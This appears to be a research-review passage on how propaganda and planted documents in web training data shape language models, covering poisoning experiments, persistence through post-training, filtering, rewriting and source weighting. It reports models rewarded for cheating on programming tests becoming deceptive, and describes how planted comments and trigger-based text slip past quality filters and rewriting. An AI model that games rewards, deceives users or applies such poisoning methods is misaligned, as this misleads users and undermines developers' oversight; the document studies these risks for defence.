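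Less than one per cent might have been enough. Tice and colleagues didn't test a smaller share, but their base models reached roughly their final scores early in midtraining, which suggests that they didn't need all the text. Adding about 500 million tokens only during midtraining changed the base models' choices more than spreading ten times as much over the whole of training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used only about five million tokens, on a model that had already finished its main training. A year of Pravda articles contains more than 500 million tokens. But a propagandist who publishes on the open web can't choose when a model trains on the articles, as the researchers could with their documents.

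As with factual claims, the amount of text needed may also depend on how much other text covers the same subject. Tice and colleagues used a broad word filter that flagged about 9 per cent of their pretraining text as related to AI, so their synthetic documents made up roughly a tenth of the text on that subject. Anyone trying to change how AI systems behave in general would face a great deal of competing material. Probably very little text covers how a responsible chatbot should answer questions on, say, Turkmenistan's courts, so a few thousand varied articles could make up most of it. None of these experiments tested such a narrow target.

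## Does later training remove the effect?

Post-training can remove most of what a model learned from planted documents, but not reliably. In one experiment, the documents' advantage disappeared after training on a few thousand ordinary conversations, while in another, a large effect remained after millions. This matters because most people use assistants rather than base models, and developers shape an assistant's stated values mainly in post-training.

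One view is that post-training overwrites earlier tendencies, so the weights no longer contain them. The other is that it only suppresses them in the kinds of conversation it includes, so they remain in the weights and can return. A newly released model that gives balanced answers fits both views. The views differ about what the model will do if someone trains it further or asks it something unusual.

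### When a model's stances form

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the answers of four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The paper calls the results values, though most are closer to what earlier sections call stances.

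Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example conversations. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights trained on real ChatGPT conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the stage. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15 instead. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold political views.

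The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed these stances. In the two popular datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, both answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed mainly in style. The team then wrote pairs in which the two answers took opposite positions. Training on these pairs raised support for immigration by 0.53 with one common method but had almost no effect with another.

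Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar result for much larger models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe requests and cheating at programming. Neither study shows how much of the behaviour came from pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues chose not to address that question, and Google DeepMind credits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together.

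To separate the two, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, to rule out a preference for whichever country came first. Six of the base models ranged from roughly even odds to about two to one against China. (The seventh behaved as if it had already had some post-training.)

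Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from about even odds to 18 to one in China's favour. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and seven companies are too few to establish a pattern.

The Qwen result shows that post-training can create a strong political lean that the same test doesn't find in the base model. Pretraining may still have an influence, because a base model may have preferences that a forced choice between two letters doesn't reveal, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. All seven base models were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, as Waight and colleagues' explanation of the language gap predicts, but the differences were mostly small and one model hardly ever answered with either letter.

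### Evidence that earlier tendencies remain

The best-known argument for the second view is that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs them (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Resist Alignment*).

Their measure comes from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space, because a token to which the model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes three. The compression rate is the encoded length divided by the original length, so a lower rate means the model fits the text better.

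Ji and colleagues then consider a model that has learned a large dataset and a small one, and ask what happens when a little new data disturbs it. In their derivation, the fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

(change for small dataset) / (change for large dataset) ≈ (size of large dataset) / (size of small dataset)

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The Olmo 3 models had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, so the formula implies that a disturbance would damage the post-training about 130 times as much as the pretraining. This figure is only an illustration, because the derivation treats the model as learning all the data together, whereas post-training actually comes last, which should give it more influence than its size suggests.

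In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, which the team interprets as the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models (up to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. If this trend continues at larger sizes, post-training may be less durable in the models people use.

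This experiment doesn't show that ordinary further training would bring a pretrained tendency back, because the second round of training taught the models to be unsafe. They were learning new behaviour as well as losing old behaviour.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 unfinished sentences before and after post-training. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster for the American people, and it called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment. The post-trained model described both neutrally. Tam had previously found a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. On the 84 sentences, the post-trained model's activity covered less than a quarter of the base model's range along this direction, but artificially pushing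 the activity along it could still make the post-trained model's writing more partisan.

The comparison of ranges is uncertain because the direction came from the post-trained model and may not measure partisanship in the base model. But the completions show that the base model had learned to imitate many partisans rather than hold one political position, and that post-training taught it to sound like none of them. A propaganda campaign would add another voice for the model to imitate, and post-training might keep that voice out of ordinary answers without removing it from the model.

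There is also evidence from preferences that have nothing to do with politics. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their score for the depth of a preference is

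depth = (share of direct answers giving the favourite) × (share of reworded answers giving the same one)

After supervised fine-tuning, the model always chose the monarch butterfly when asked directly and 93 per cent of the time in the reworded versions, for a score of 0.93. It chose 42, its favourite random number, 73 per cent of the time when asked directly but only 13 per cent of the time in the reworded versions, for a score of 0.09.

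The base model showed deep preferences on 9.8 per cent of the questions, and the model after all the post-training showed them on 12.6 per cent. Shallow preferences, which depended on the wording of a question, rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent, so post-training mostly added shallow ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the shallowest.

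Vo and colleagues also report that deep preferences are harder to remove, since further training reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. This is weak evidence, because shallow preferences were more than twice as common after supervised fine-tuning, and both kinds fell by about two fifths from their shares at that point.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between base models. It found that the resulting models' patterns of cognitive bias (systematic errors of judgement) depended more on the base model than on the instruction data.

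Pretraining may even influence how answers are scored in post-training. Many developers train assistants to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which is itself an adapted language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma-based model and a Llama-based model on the same human preferences. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". More generally, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships.

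Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models and found that about 100,000 pairs of answers largely closed this gap. Even then, reward models built from Qwen still differed from both of the others. A gap also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original model. The tests relied on single words, and nobody knows which pretraining text caused the differences. Still, developers can't assume that the standard applied in post-training is independent of the web text whose effects it is supposed to correct.

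### What survived when researchers planted the text

The studies above compare models whose training data differed in many ways or was not public. Experiments that add known documents to a model's training data and then post-train the model test the question more directly, but their results conflict.

Tice and colleagues found the most durable effect. They gave all their models the same post-training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had earlier trained on examples of AI behaving well chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline model.

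The model that had trained on bad examples throughout also ended up better than the baseline, though it had been worse before post-training, possibly because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour can learn more easily to avoid it. But the harm lasted in some variants that trained on the bad examples only late, during midtraining or in an extra stage afterwards. Timing mattered less for good examples. The model that trained on them throughout ended up making misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time in this comparison, compared with 15.2 per cent for the one that saw them only in the extra stage, about the last 1 per cent of training.

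The post-training included about 176,000 safety examples, but most were about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the tests measured deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model with good examples became slightly worse during post-training. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect would survive post-training aimed at the behaviour the tests measured.

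In the animal study, much less training was enough to undo the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one model on compassionate documents and another on compassionate conversations, then trained both on ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Model trained on documents | Model trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
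| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 points to 6 and then to almost nothing. The document model could still have kept some compassion, because the other model had also learned compassion and its score rose during the unrelated training. But the document model's score fell 29 points in the first 2,500 examples, so the effect is hard to call robust.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh nevertheless list an effect that survives later fine-tuning among their main contributions. Some of their results support this. The increase in compassion for humans was still statistically significant after further training, and reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, did not reduce compassion for animals. They also conclude that documents were more robust than conversations, but this doesn't fit the scores in the table.

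The animal study suggests that its result differs from that of Tice and colleagues because it added documents to a model that was already an assistant, rather than to a base model. But supervised fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in one of the study's own experiments that started from a base model. The amount of planted text seems a better explanation. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens in their main experiment and 500 million in the late variants, compared with about 5 million in the animal study. Graf and colleagues also used relatively little text, at most 52 million tokens, and their 19-point shift in company preferences shrank to about 3 points after fine-tuning.

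Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the documents from Tice and colleagues had a smaller effect on a stronger reasoning model. They also tested a copy of the model that had read neither the good examples nor the bad ones. In conversations, both copies that had read documents behaved as well as the copy that hadn't, or better. When the model acted as an agent, for example on programming problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. Most of the conversation scores improved as reinforcement learning continued, whichever documents the model had read.

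This is a serious problem for anyone, well-meaning or not, who hopes to give a model lasting values with documents alone. But all three models scored much higher on the multiple-choice questions than Tice and colleagues' models, which left less room for a difference. Korbak and colleagues also left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect. Commercial assistants do get safety training, which could weaken or build on what they learned from documents.

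Planted text seems to last better when post-training supports it. In further work on the method behind the cheese experiment, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about intended behaviour, followed by 1,250 to 80,000 matching examples. At every number of examples, these models misbehaved less as agents than models trained only on the examples. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar sequence for Gemini 3 Flash, in which the training conversations effectively established the traits, even in unfamiliar situations.

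### New associations and old ones

Even if a planted belief survives, it may not influence what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking. A model rewarded for cheating on programming tests during reinforcement learning often starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users, probably because pretraining text associates cheating with bad character. Developers can prevent the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during this training that cheating is acceptable in this case.

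Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. In every test, the trained model endorsed this view much more often than the original model did, even when another speaker argued against it. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

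The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. This suggests that the belief had not replaced the old association, since the model should then have learned to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable still largely prevented the misalignment.

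A second set of about 19,000 documents did influence later learning. The documents linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Llama had not strongly associated the two before. After training on the documents and then learning to cheat during reinforcement learning, it gave consequentialist reasons for moral choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone.

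Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can form a new association but are poor at overriding an old one. The evidence comes from one model and one set of programming problems, with only four or five runs for each condition. The first set of documents may also have backfired by making the connection between cheating and misbehaviour more prominent. The two experiments also differed in aim, since one was meant to prevent a change and the other to cause one.

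If the distinction also holds for politics, campaigns should have a more lasting influence on new subjects than on settled ones, though nobody has tested this with real propaganda. If thousands of articles called a newly founded party corrupt, a model would have no earlier associations with the party. Post-training that later taught the model to be wary of corrupt organisations might then make it wary of the party as well. Denials of the Bucha massacre, however, would have to compete with everything the model has learned about the massacre and the war. The model might learn to repeat the denial when asked about Bucha, which would still mislead the person asking, but continue to reason from the older material elsewhere.

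### Why the results are hard to compare

The main experiments differ in almost everything that might affect the outcome.

| Experiment | Model | Planted text | Later training | Did it cover the same subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens of conversations, then 270,000 pairs | Hardly |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion weights | 5 million tokens | Up to 5,000 examples | No |
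| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens | Reasoning training, amount not given | No |
| Jose and Stastny | 70 billion weights | 200 million tokens | Reinforcement learning on 103 problems | Yes |

The amount of later training can't explain by itself why some effects last better than others. The effect in the animal study shrank after 2,500 examples, while the effect Tice and colleagues found lasted through more than two million conversations. The animal study's effect shrank even though the later examples had nothing to do with animals, so leaving a subject out of post-training doesn't guarantee that an effect will last. The role of model size is hardest to assess, because no experiment planted the same documents in small and large models and then gave them the same post-training.

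A better comparison would train base models of several sizes on the same planted documents and keep a copy of each model that had not seen them. Researchers would then vary how much post-training the models received and whether it addressed the documents' subject. They would test every model on realistic tasks as well as on questions resembling the documents. They could then train the models a little more on unrelated text. If a planted tendency disappeared during post-training but returned after this extra training, post-training had hidden the tendency without removing it.

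The experiment closest to real propaganda so far is by Waight and colleagues. After assistant training, their model's answers still favoured the Chinese government, though less strongly when that training was in Chinese.

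## What can filtering the training data do?

Filtering removes text before a model trains on it, so developers don't have to undo its effects in post-training. They can easily remove pages from known propaganda sites, but it's much harder to remove the same claims from ordinary websites without losing honest writing on those subjects. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much filtering out propaganda changes what a model believes.

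### TildeOpen's Russian text

The clearest published case is TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* describes two steps, the first of which was to remove every page from domains on public blocklists or Tilde's own blocklists, including the Pravda network and Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. The paper calls this a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice. The EU rules it cites prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, but the paper doesn't explain why training a model counts as either.

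The developers still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups documents by the words that often occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords were about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5 per cent of Russian documents. Tilde kept 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so if the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens.

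This second rule ignores what a document argues. A Russian-language report by exiled journalists on the Bucha massacre would go into the same cluster as a text denying the massacre, and Tilde would remove both. The justification is that Russian law had already silenced one side. Since March 2022, Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, and a December 2022 law widened the restrictions on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. Tilde kept text on these subjects in other languages because people write it in countries where they can express competing views.

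Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Training took about 1.5 million GPU hours, too many for the developers to repeat it without the filter for comparison. They also ran no tests of political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that such strict filtering may have kept it from learning some things about Russian society, for example from forum discussions.

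The filter might even have created a data void. Some Russian documents about business or sport mention the war in passing, and these are now most of the Russian text about the war in the model's training data. If they repeat official phrases, the official version's share of that text may not have fallen. The model can also learn about the war from text in Ukrainian, Polish or English, but a belief learned in one language may carry over only partly to another.

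### What a blocklist misses

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a blocklist catches. In January 2024 they put queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives to four search engines in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages that came up and judged that 388 supported the narrative in question. A blocklist of propaganda domains, merged from four public sources, caught only 35 per cent of the 388, and 57 per cent of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative.

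Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69 per cent were on the websites of mainstream news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were hurting Europe instead. A blocklist might do better on a raw web crawl, because search engines tend to favour established sites. But the Chinese evidence also suggests that a blocklist would miss many pages, since only 12 per cent of those with official wording came from known government or news websites.

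Filtering can also miss new sites. Tilde looked for unsuitable sources among the 300 most common domains in each language, which would not include a site that opened last month. Developers have one advantage over search engines, which is that they train on pages months after collecting them and can filter an older crawl with an up-to-date blocklist. This removes sites that investigators have exposed since the crawl, but not articles from those sites that were copied elsewhere.

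### Duplicates and coordinated publishing

Removing duplicates only catches copies among the documents a developer compares. FineWeb's developers compared pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the dataset again with each new crawl. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, and calculated that removing duplicates across all the crawls would leave 58 million, which means each article appeared about twice on average.

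Removing duplicates doesn't change propaganda's share of the text on a subject if honest articles are repeated just as often. But independent outlets have increasingly blocked crawlers, and filtering can't restore the journalism that is missing as a result. Li and colleagues compared editorially independent state-funded outlets, such as the BBC, with government-controlled ones in the English crawls. The number of pages from the independent outlets fell several-fold in 2024, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. By mid-2025 controlled outlets supplied 93 per cent of state media pages, up from 39 per cent in 2013.

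Duplicates can also reveal a coordinated campaign, but developers usually delete this evidence when they keep only one copy. Before doing so, they could check whether the same text appeared within hours on dozens of sites that share an owner, software or an advertising code. Investigators used such shared features to connect the Pravda sites. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for harmful material before anyone trains on them, and this check could be part of that audit. The check would have to consider ownership as well as text, because news agency stories also appear on hundreds of sites at once. A campaign could evade the text comparison by having a language model reword every copy.

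### Judging each page by its content

The quality classifiers that developers already use do little to filter out false claims. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write comments that promoted falsehoods, inserted them into saved web pages and ran the pages through Olmo 3's filters. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored almost 300 times the quality threshold for its topic. GPT-4.1 then got feedback and several more attempts, but its later comments were not significantly more likely to get through. The rest of the page probably affects the score more than the comment does.

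A language model can instead classify each page by whether it supports a propaganda narrative. GPT-5.4, the best model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, flagged 69 per cent of the pages that supported a narrative, and 73 per cent of the pages it flagged did support one. Smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without endorsing it.

People also find it hard to tell propaganda from opinion. Two coders read most pages, and a third settled 16 per cent of the cases. The first two disagreed on a quarter of the pages that discussed whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 5 per cent of those that discussed whether Ukraine's army has a Nazi ideology. A classifier will be least reliable on questions where this distinction is hardest to make.

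All these pages came from searches for propaganda narratives, and 18 per cent of them supported one. Propaganda is far rarer in a web crawl, so most of the documents that even a very accurate classifier discarded would not be propaganda. Suppose that 100 of a million documents (0.01 per cent) are propaganda, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would discard 95 propaganda documents and about 10,000 others.

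| | Propaganda | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 100 | 999,900 |
| Discarded | 95 | 9,999 |
| Kept | 5 | 989,901 |

The classifier discards 10,094 documents, about 1 per cent of the corpus, and only 0.94 per cent of those are propaganda. (The assumed 0.01 per cent is generous, since the Pravda network's English pages come to only about 0.002 per cent of a crawl.)

Losing 1 per cent of the corpus matters little in itself, because developers already discard most of what they collect. It matters more which documents they lose. Suppose 20,000 of the million documents are about the war and related politics, and these include all the propaganda and all the classifier's mistakes. The classifier would then delete half of the honest writing on the subject. Even so, propaganda's share of the documents on the subject would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent.

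More generally, filtering changes the odds that a document on the subject is propaganda:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r)/(1 − f)

where *r* is the share of propaganda that the filter removes and *f* is the share of other documents on the subject that it removes by mistake. The results from Tonneau and colleagues imply that *f* was about 10 per cent for the blocklist and 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. The blocklist would therefore multiply the odds by 0.72, and GPT-5.4 would multiply them by 0.33. If ten of the twelve pages about an obscure village are propaganda, the odds are five to one. The blocklist would on average reduce propaganda's share from 83 per cent to 78 per cent, and GPT-5.4 would reduce it to 62 per cent. Filters as good as these would still leave propaganda in the majority where almost nobody else has written.

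Filtering in two stages can reduce both computation and error. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* did this to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. It kept the documents that contained fewer than two terms from a word list, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent the rest to a trained classifier. In the example above, if the tenth sent to the classifier contained all the propaganda and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would discard about 1,100 documents instead of 10,100, and 9 per cent of those discarded would be propaganda. The error rate would probably rise, though, because the flagged documents are the hardest to judge. A propaganda story and an article debunking it may use nearly the same words, whereas instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever writes them.

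Filters can also remove parts of a page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In its 1.8-billion-weight models, learning medicine from the filtered data took about 7,000 times as much computation as from unfiltered data, and the method was more effective in larger models. A similar filter for propaganda could cut a planted comment and keep the article above it. But propaganda is probably harder to detect than medical text, which has a distinctive vocabulary, because a false sentence about a battle looks much like a true one.

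### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text. They inserted four kinds of planted text into pages that had passed the quality filters, using at least 257 pages for each kind, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages where it survived |
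|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by an answer to a harmful request | 6.7% (trigger), 70.0% (answer) |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a good defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against saturation. The rewriting model is meant to preserve a page's meaning, which includes any false claims. Rewriting might even help a propagandist by turning clumsy machine translation into fluent prose, removing a sign that the source is unreliable. However, the test used claims about companies such as Boeing and Airbus, and a model might be more likely to drop a well-known political falsehood.

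Graf and colleagues also propose three defences against planted comments, but did not test them. Developers could separate comments from the main text of a page, then either delete them or filter them more strictly. This would stop the attack most directly, but would also lose some useful discussion. They could also weight text by its source, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Finally, they could compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as suspicious. Honest comments also arrive after publication, so this method would need further evidence of coordination, such as the same claim appearing on many unrelated pages between two crawls.

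Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect. These measures would not affect the Pravda network, which publishes on its own sites.

### Removing a whole subject

Tice and colleagues ran the best controlled test of what removing text does to a model's behaviour, though the text they removed was about AI. Besides the models trained on good or bad examples of AI behaviour, they trained one on data with most writing about AI removed. They excluded documents that contained certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or the name of a fictional killer computer, or certain combinations of terms, such as "robot" and "deceives". The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining data,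 and the team replaced these documents with extra copies of others.

The filtered base model chose the misaligned option on 31 per cent of the article questions and 22 per cent of the held-out textbook questions, compared with 45 and 40 per cent for the unfiltered model. After post-training, its average score on general ability tests was only a point lower. Adding good examples to unfiltered data worked much better than filtering, with rates of 9 and 6 per cent. Doing both worked slightly better still in most base models, but that extra benefit largely disappeared after post-training.

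The team chose to remove too much rather than too little. It adjusted the word list until it caught all 230 relevant documents in a labelled sample, so that result doesn't show how much the filter missed elsewhere. The removed documents included a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. Because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing, the experiment can't show that removing the negative portrayals caused the effect.

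Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering helped less than adding good examples because it left the model unfamiliar with the dilemmas in the test. The good examples often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. For propaganda, the closest equivalent would be articles that state a false claim and explain why it is wrong. If the result also holds for propaganda, developers might gain more by adding such articles than by deleting the propaganda, especially on subjects where little else has been written.

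### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

Filtering by viewpoint gives developers, or the governments that regulate them, the power to decide what a model may learn. The *taz* commentary illustrates how a filter that removed every page agreeing with the Kremlin would also remove honest dissent, since the cost of sanctions to Europe is a legitimate subject for debate. Governments can also label their critics' views "propaganda". A Russian developer could comply with Russia's law on LGBT propaganda by using Tilde's method to remove the relevant clusters from every language.

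Even expert labels can change quickly. Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor, a database that rates the independence of state outlets. In 2025 it reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to state-controlled. A filter based on the new label would delete Radio Free Asia along with China's Xinhua, including articles from years when the database would have rated Radio Free Asia independent. Removing state-controlled outlets would also shrink the data for languages that already have little text. These outlets supply about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual companion and almost 5 per cent of the Belarusian ones, and much of that is presumably ordinary news.

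Another objection is that a model can't recognise propaganda if it has never read any. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models trained on some toxic text learned to represent it and ended up safer. The same may be true of political falsehoods. A model that has never seen the story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine might be easier to fool when a user or a web page presents it as news.

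Unfiltered data isn't neutral. Russian law had already removed most of one side of the argument before Tilde collected any text, and publishers with the most money or the fewest scruples can add as much as they like. Defenders of filtering can cite this imbalance, but it is a reason to restore the missing side, and Tilde filtered by topic, which deleted what remained of both sides.

Developers can filter by conduct instead of opinion. They can exclude a site because it hides its owner, copies articles in bulk or impersonates a newspaper, whatever it says about sanctions. This would remove the Pravda copies but keep the *taz* commentary. Outlets on public sanctions lists can also appeal. RT's French branch challenged the EU ban in court, although it lost. If developers exclude a deceptive site, a model can still learn about its stories from news reports and fact-checks. For these reasons,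 blocklists of demonstrably deceptive sites are much easier to defend than rules about topics or viewpoints. Developers could also give doubtful sources less weight instead of removing them.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

Outsiders can judge these choices only if companies publish them. The filters that leading laboratories have described target information about weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, then trained models from scratch. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge, measured relative to random guessing, by 33 per cent without affecting useful abilities. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as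 saying that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the companies could well be doing more, but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* had earlier found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI and xAI have since published them. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) covers pages that its crawler collected between January 2024 and June 2026. In the field for the most relevant domain names, xAI lists kinds of site, such as academic repositories and patent databases. OpenAI's *Public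 Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, applies to that model and all its later releases.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found many vague or incomplete. Readers can't tell from a list of broad source types whether a company excluded the Pravda network, or whether it also excluded *taz*.

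## Can models weigh sources instead of counting repetitions?

Developers can give trusted text more weight in training, and small experiments suggest that models can learn which sources to rely on. Nobody seems to have tested either approach against real propaganda. Both also give propagandists more reason to get their claims into the sources that carry extra weight.

### Giving trusted text more weight

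The simplest method changes the penalty that a model tries to reduce during pretraining. If p(dᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to document *i*, the weighted loss is

L = −Σ wᵢ ln p(dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the document's weight. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. A weight of 5 has much the same effect as putting five copies of the document in the training data.

Suppose that 40 documents from trusted sources blame an explosion on a gas leak, while 200 copies of a rival account blame sabotage. Without weights, the model does best by giving the leak a probability of 40/240, or 17 per cent. If the trusted documents have a weight of 5, the best probability is

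(5 × 40) / (5 × 40 + 200) = 0.5

so the 40 trusted documents count for as much as the 200 copies. Raising the probability to 90 per cent would take a weight of 45. The campaign could also respond to the weight of 5 by publishing 200 more copies, which would bring the probability down to 33 per cent. Weighting therefore makes saturation more expensive without preventing it, and it does nothing in a data void where no trusted source has written anything.

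Developers already use weights of about this size for Wikipedia. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) gives weights of roughly three in one well-known open dataset and two to five in two others. The figures for GPT-3 in DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) imply a weight of about five, since Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the dataset's 499 billion tokens (0.6 per cent) but made up 3 per cent of the training mix.

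Wikipedia usually has only one main article on a subject in each language, though, and a weight of 5 makes it count as five. That won't do much against hundreds of propaganda articles, so developers would have to trust many other sources as well. Five copies of one article probably also teach a model less than five different articles would, as Slocum and colleagues' results suggest. (Tice and colleagues' extra examples of good AI conduct work on the same principle as weighting, but for behaviour.)

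### Labelling where text comes from

Developers could instead start each document with a label showing its source. The model could then learn how much each source's claims help it predict other text.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model would learn this without being told which label to trust. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on two kinds of text. The first was definitions, which stated whom each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as source names. The second was questions and answers about the people behind the aliases. One source's definitions were always consistent with these answers, and the other's never were.

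The team then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without questions and answers to check them against. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the source with the good record. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models.

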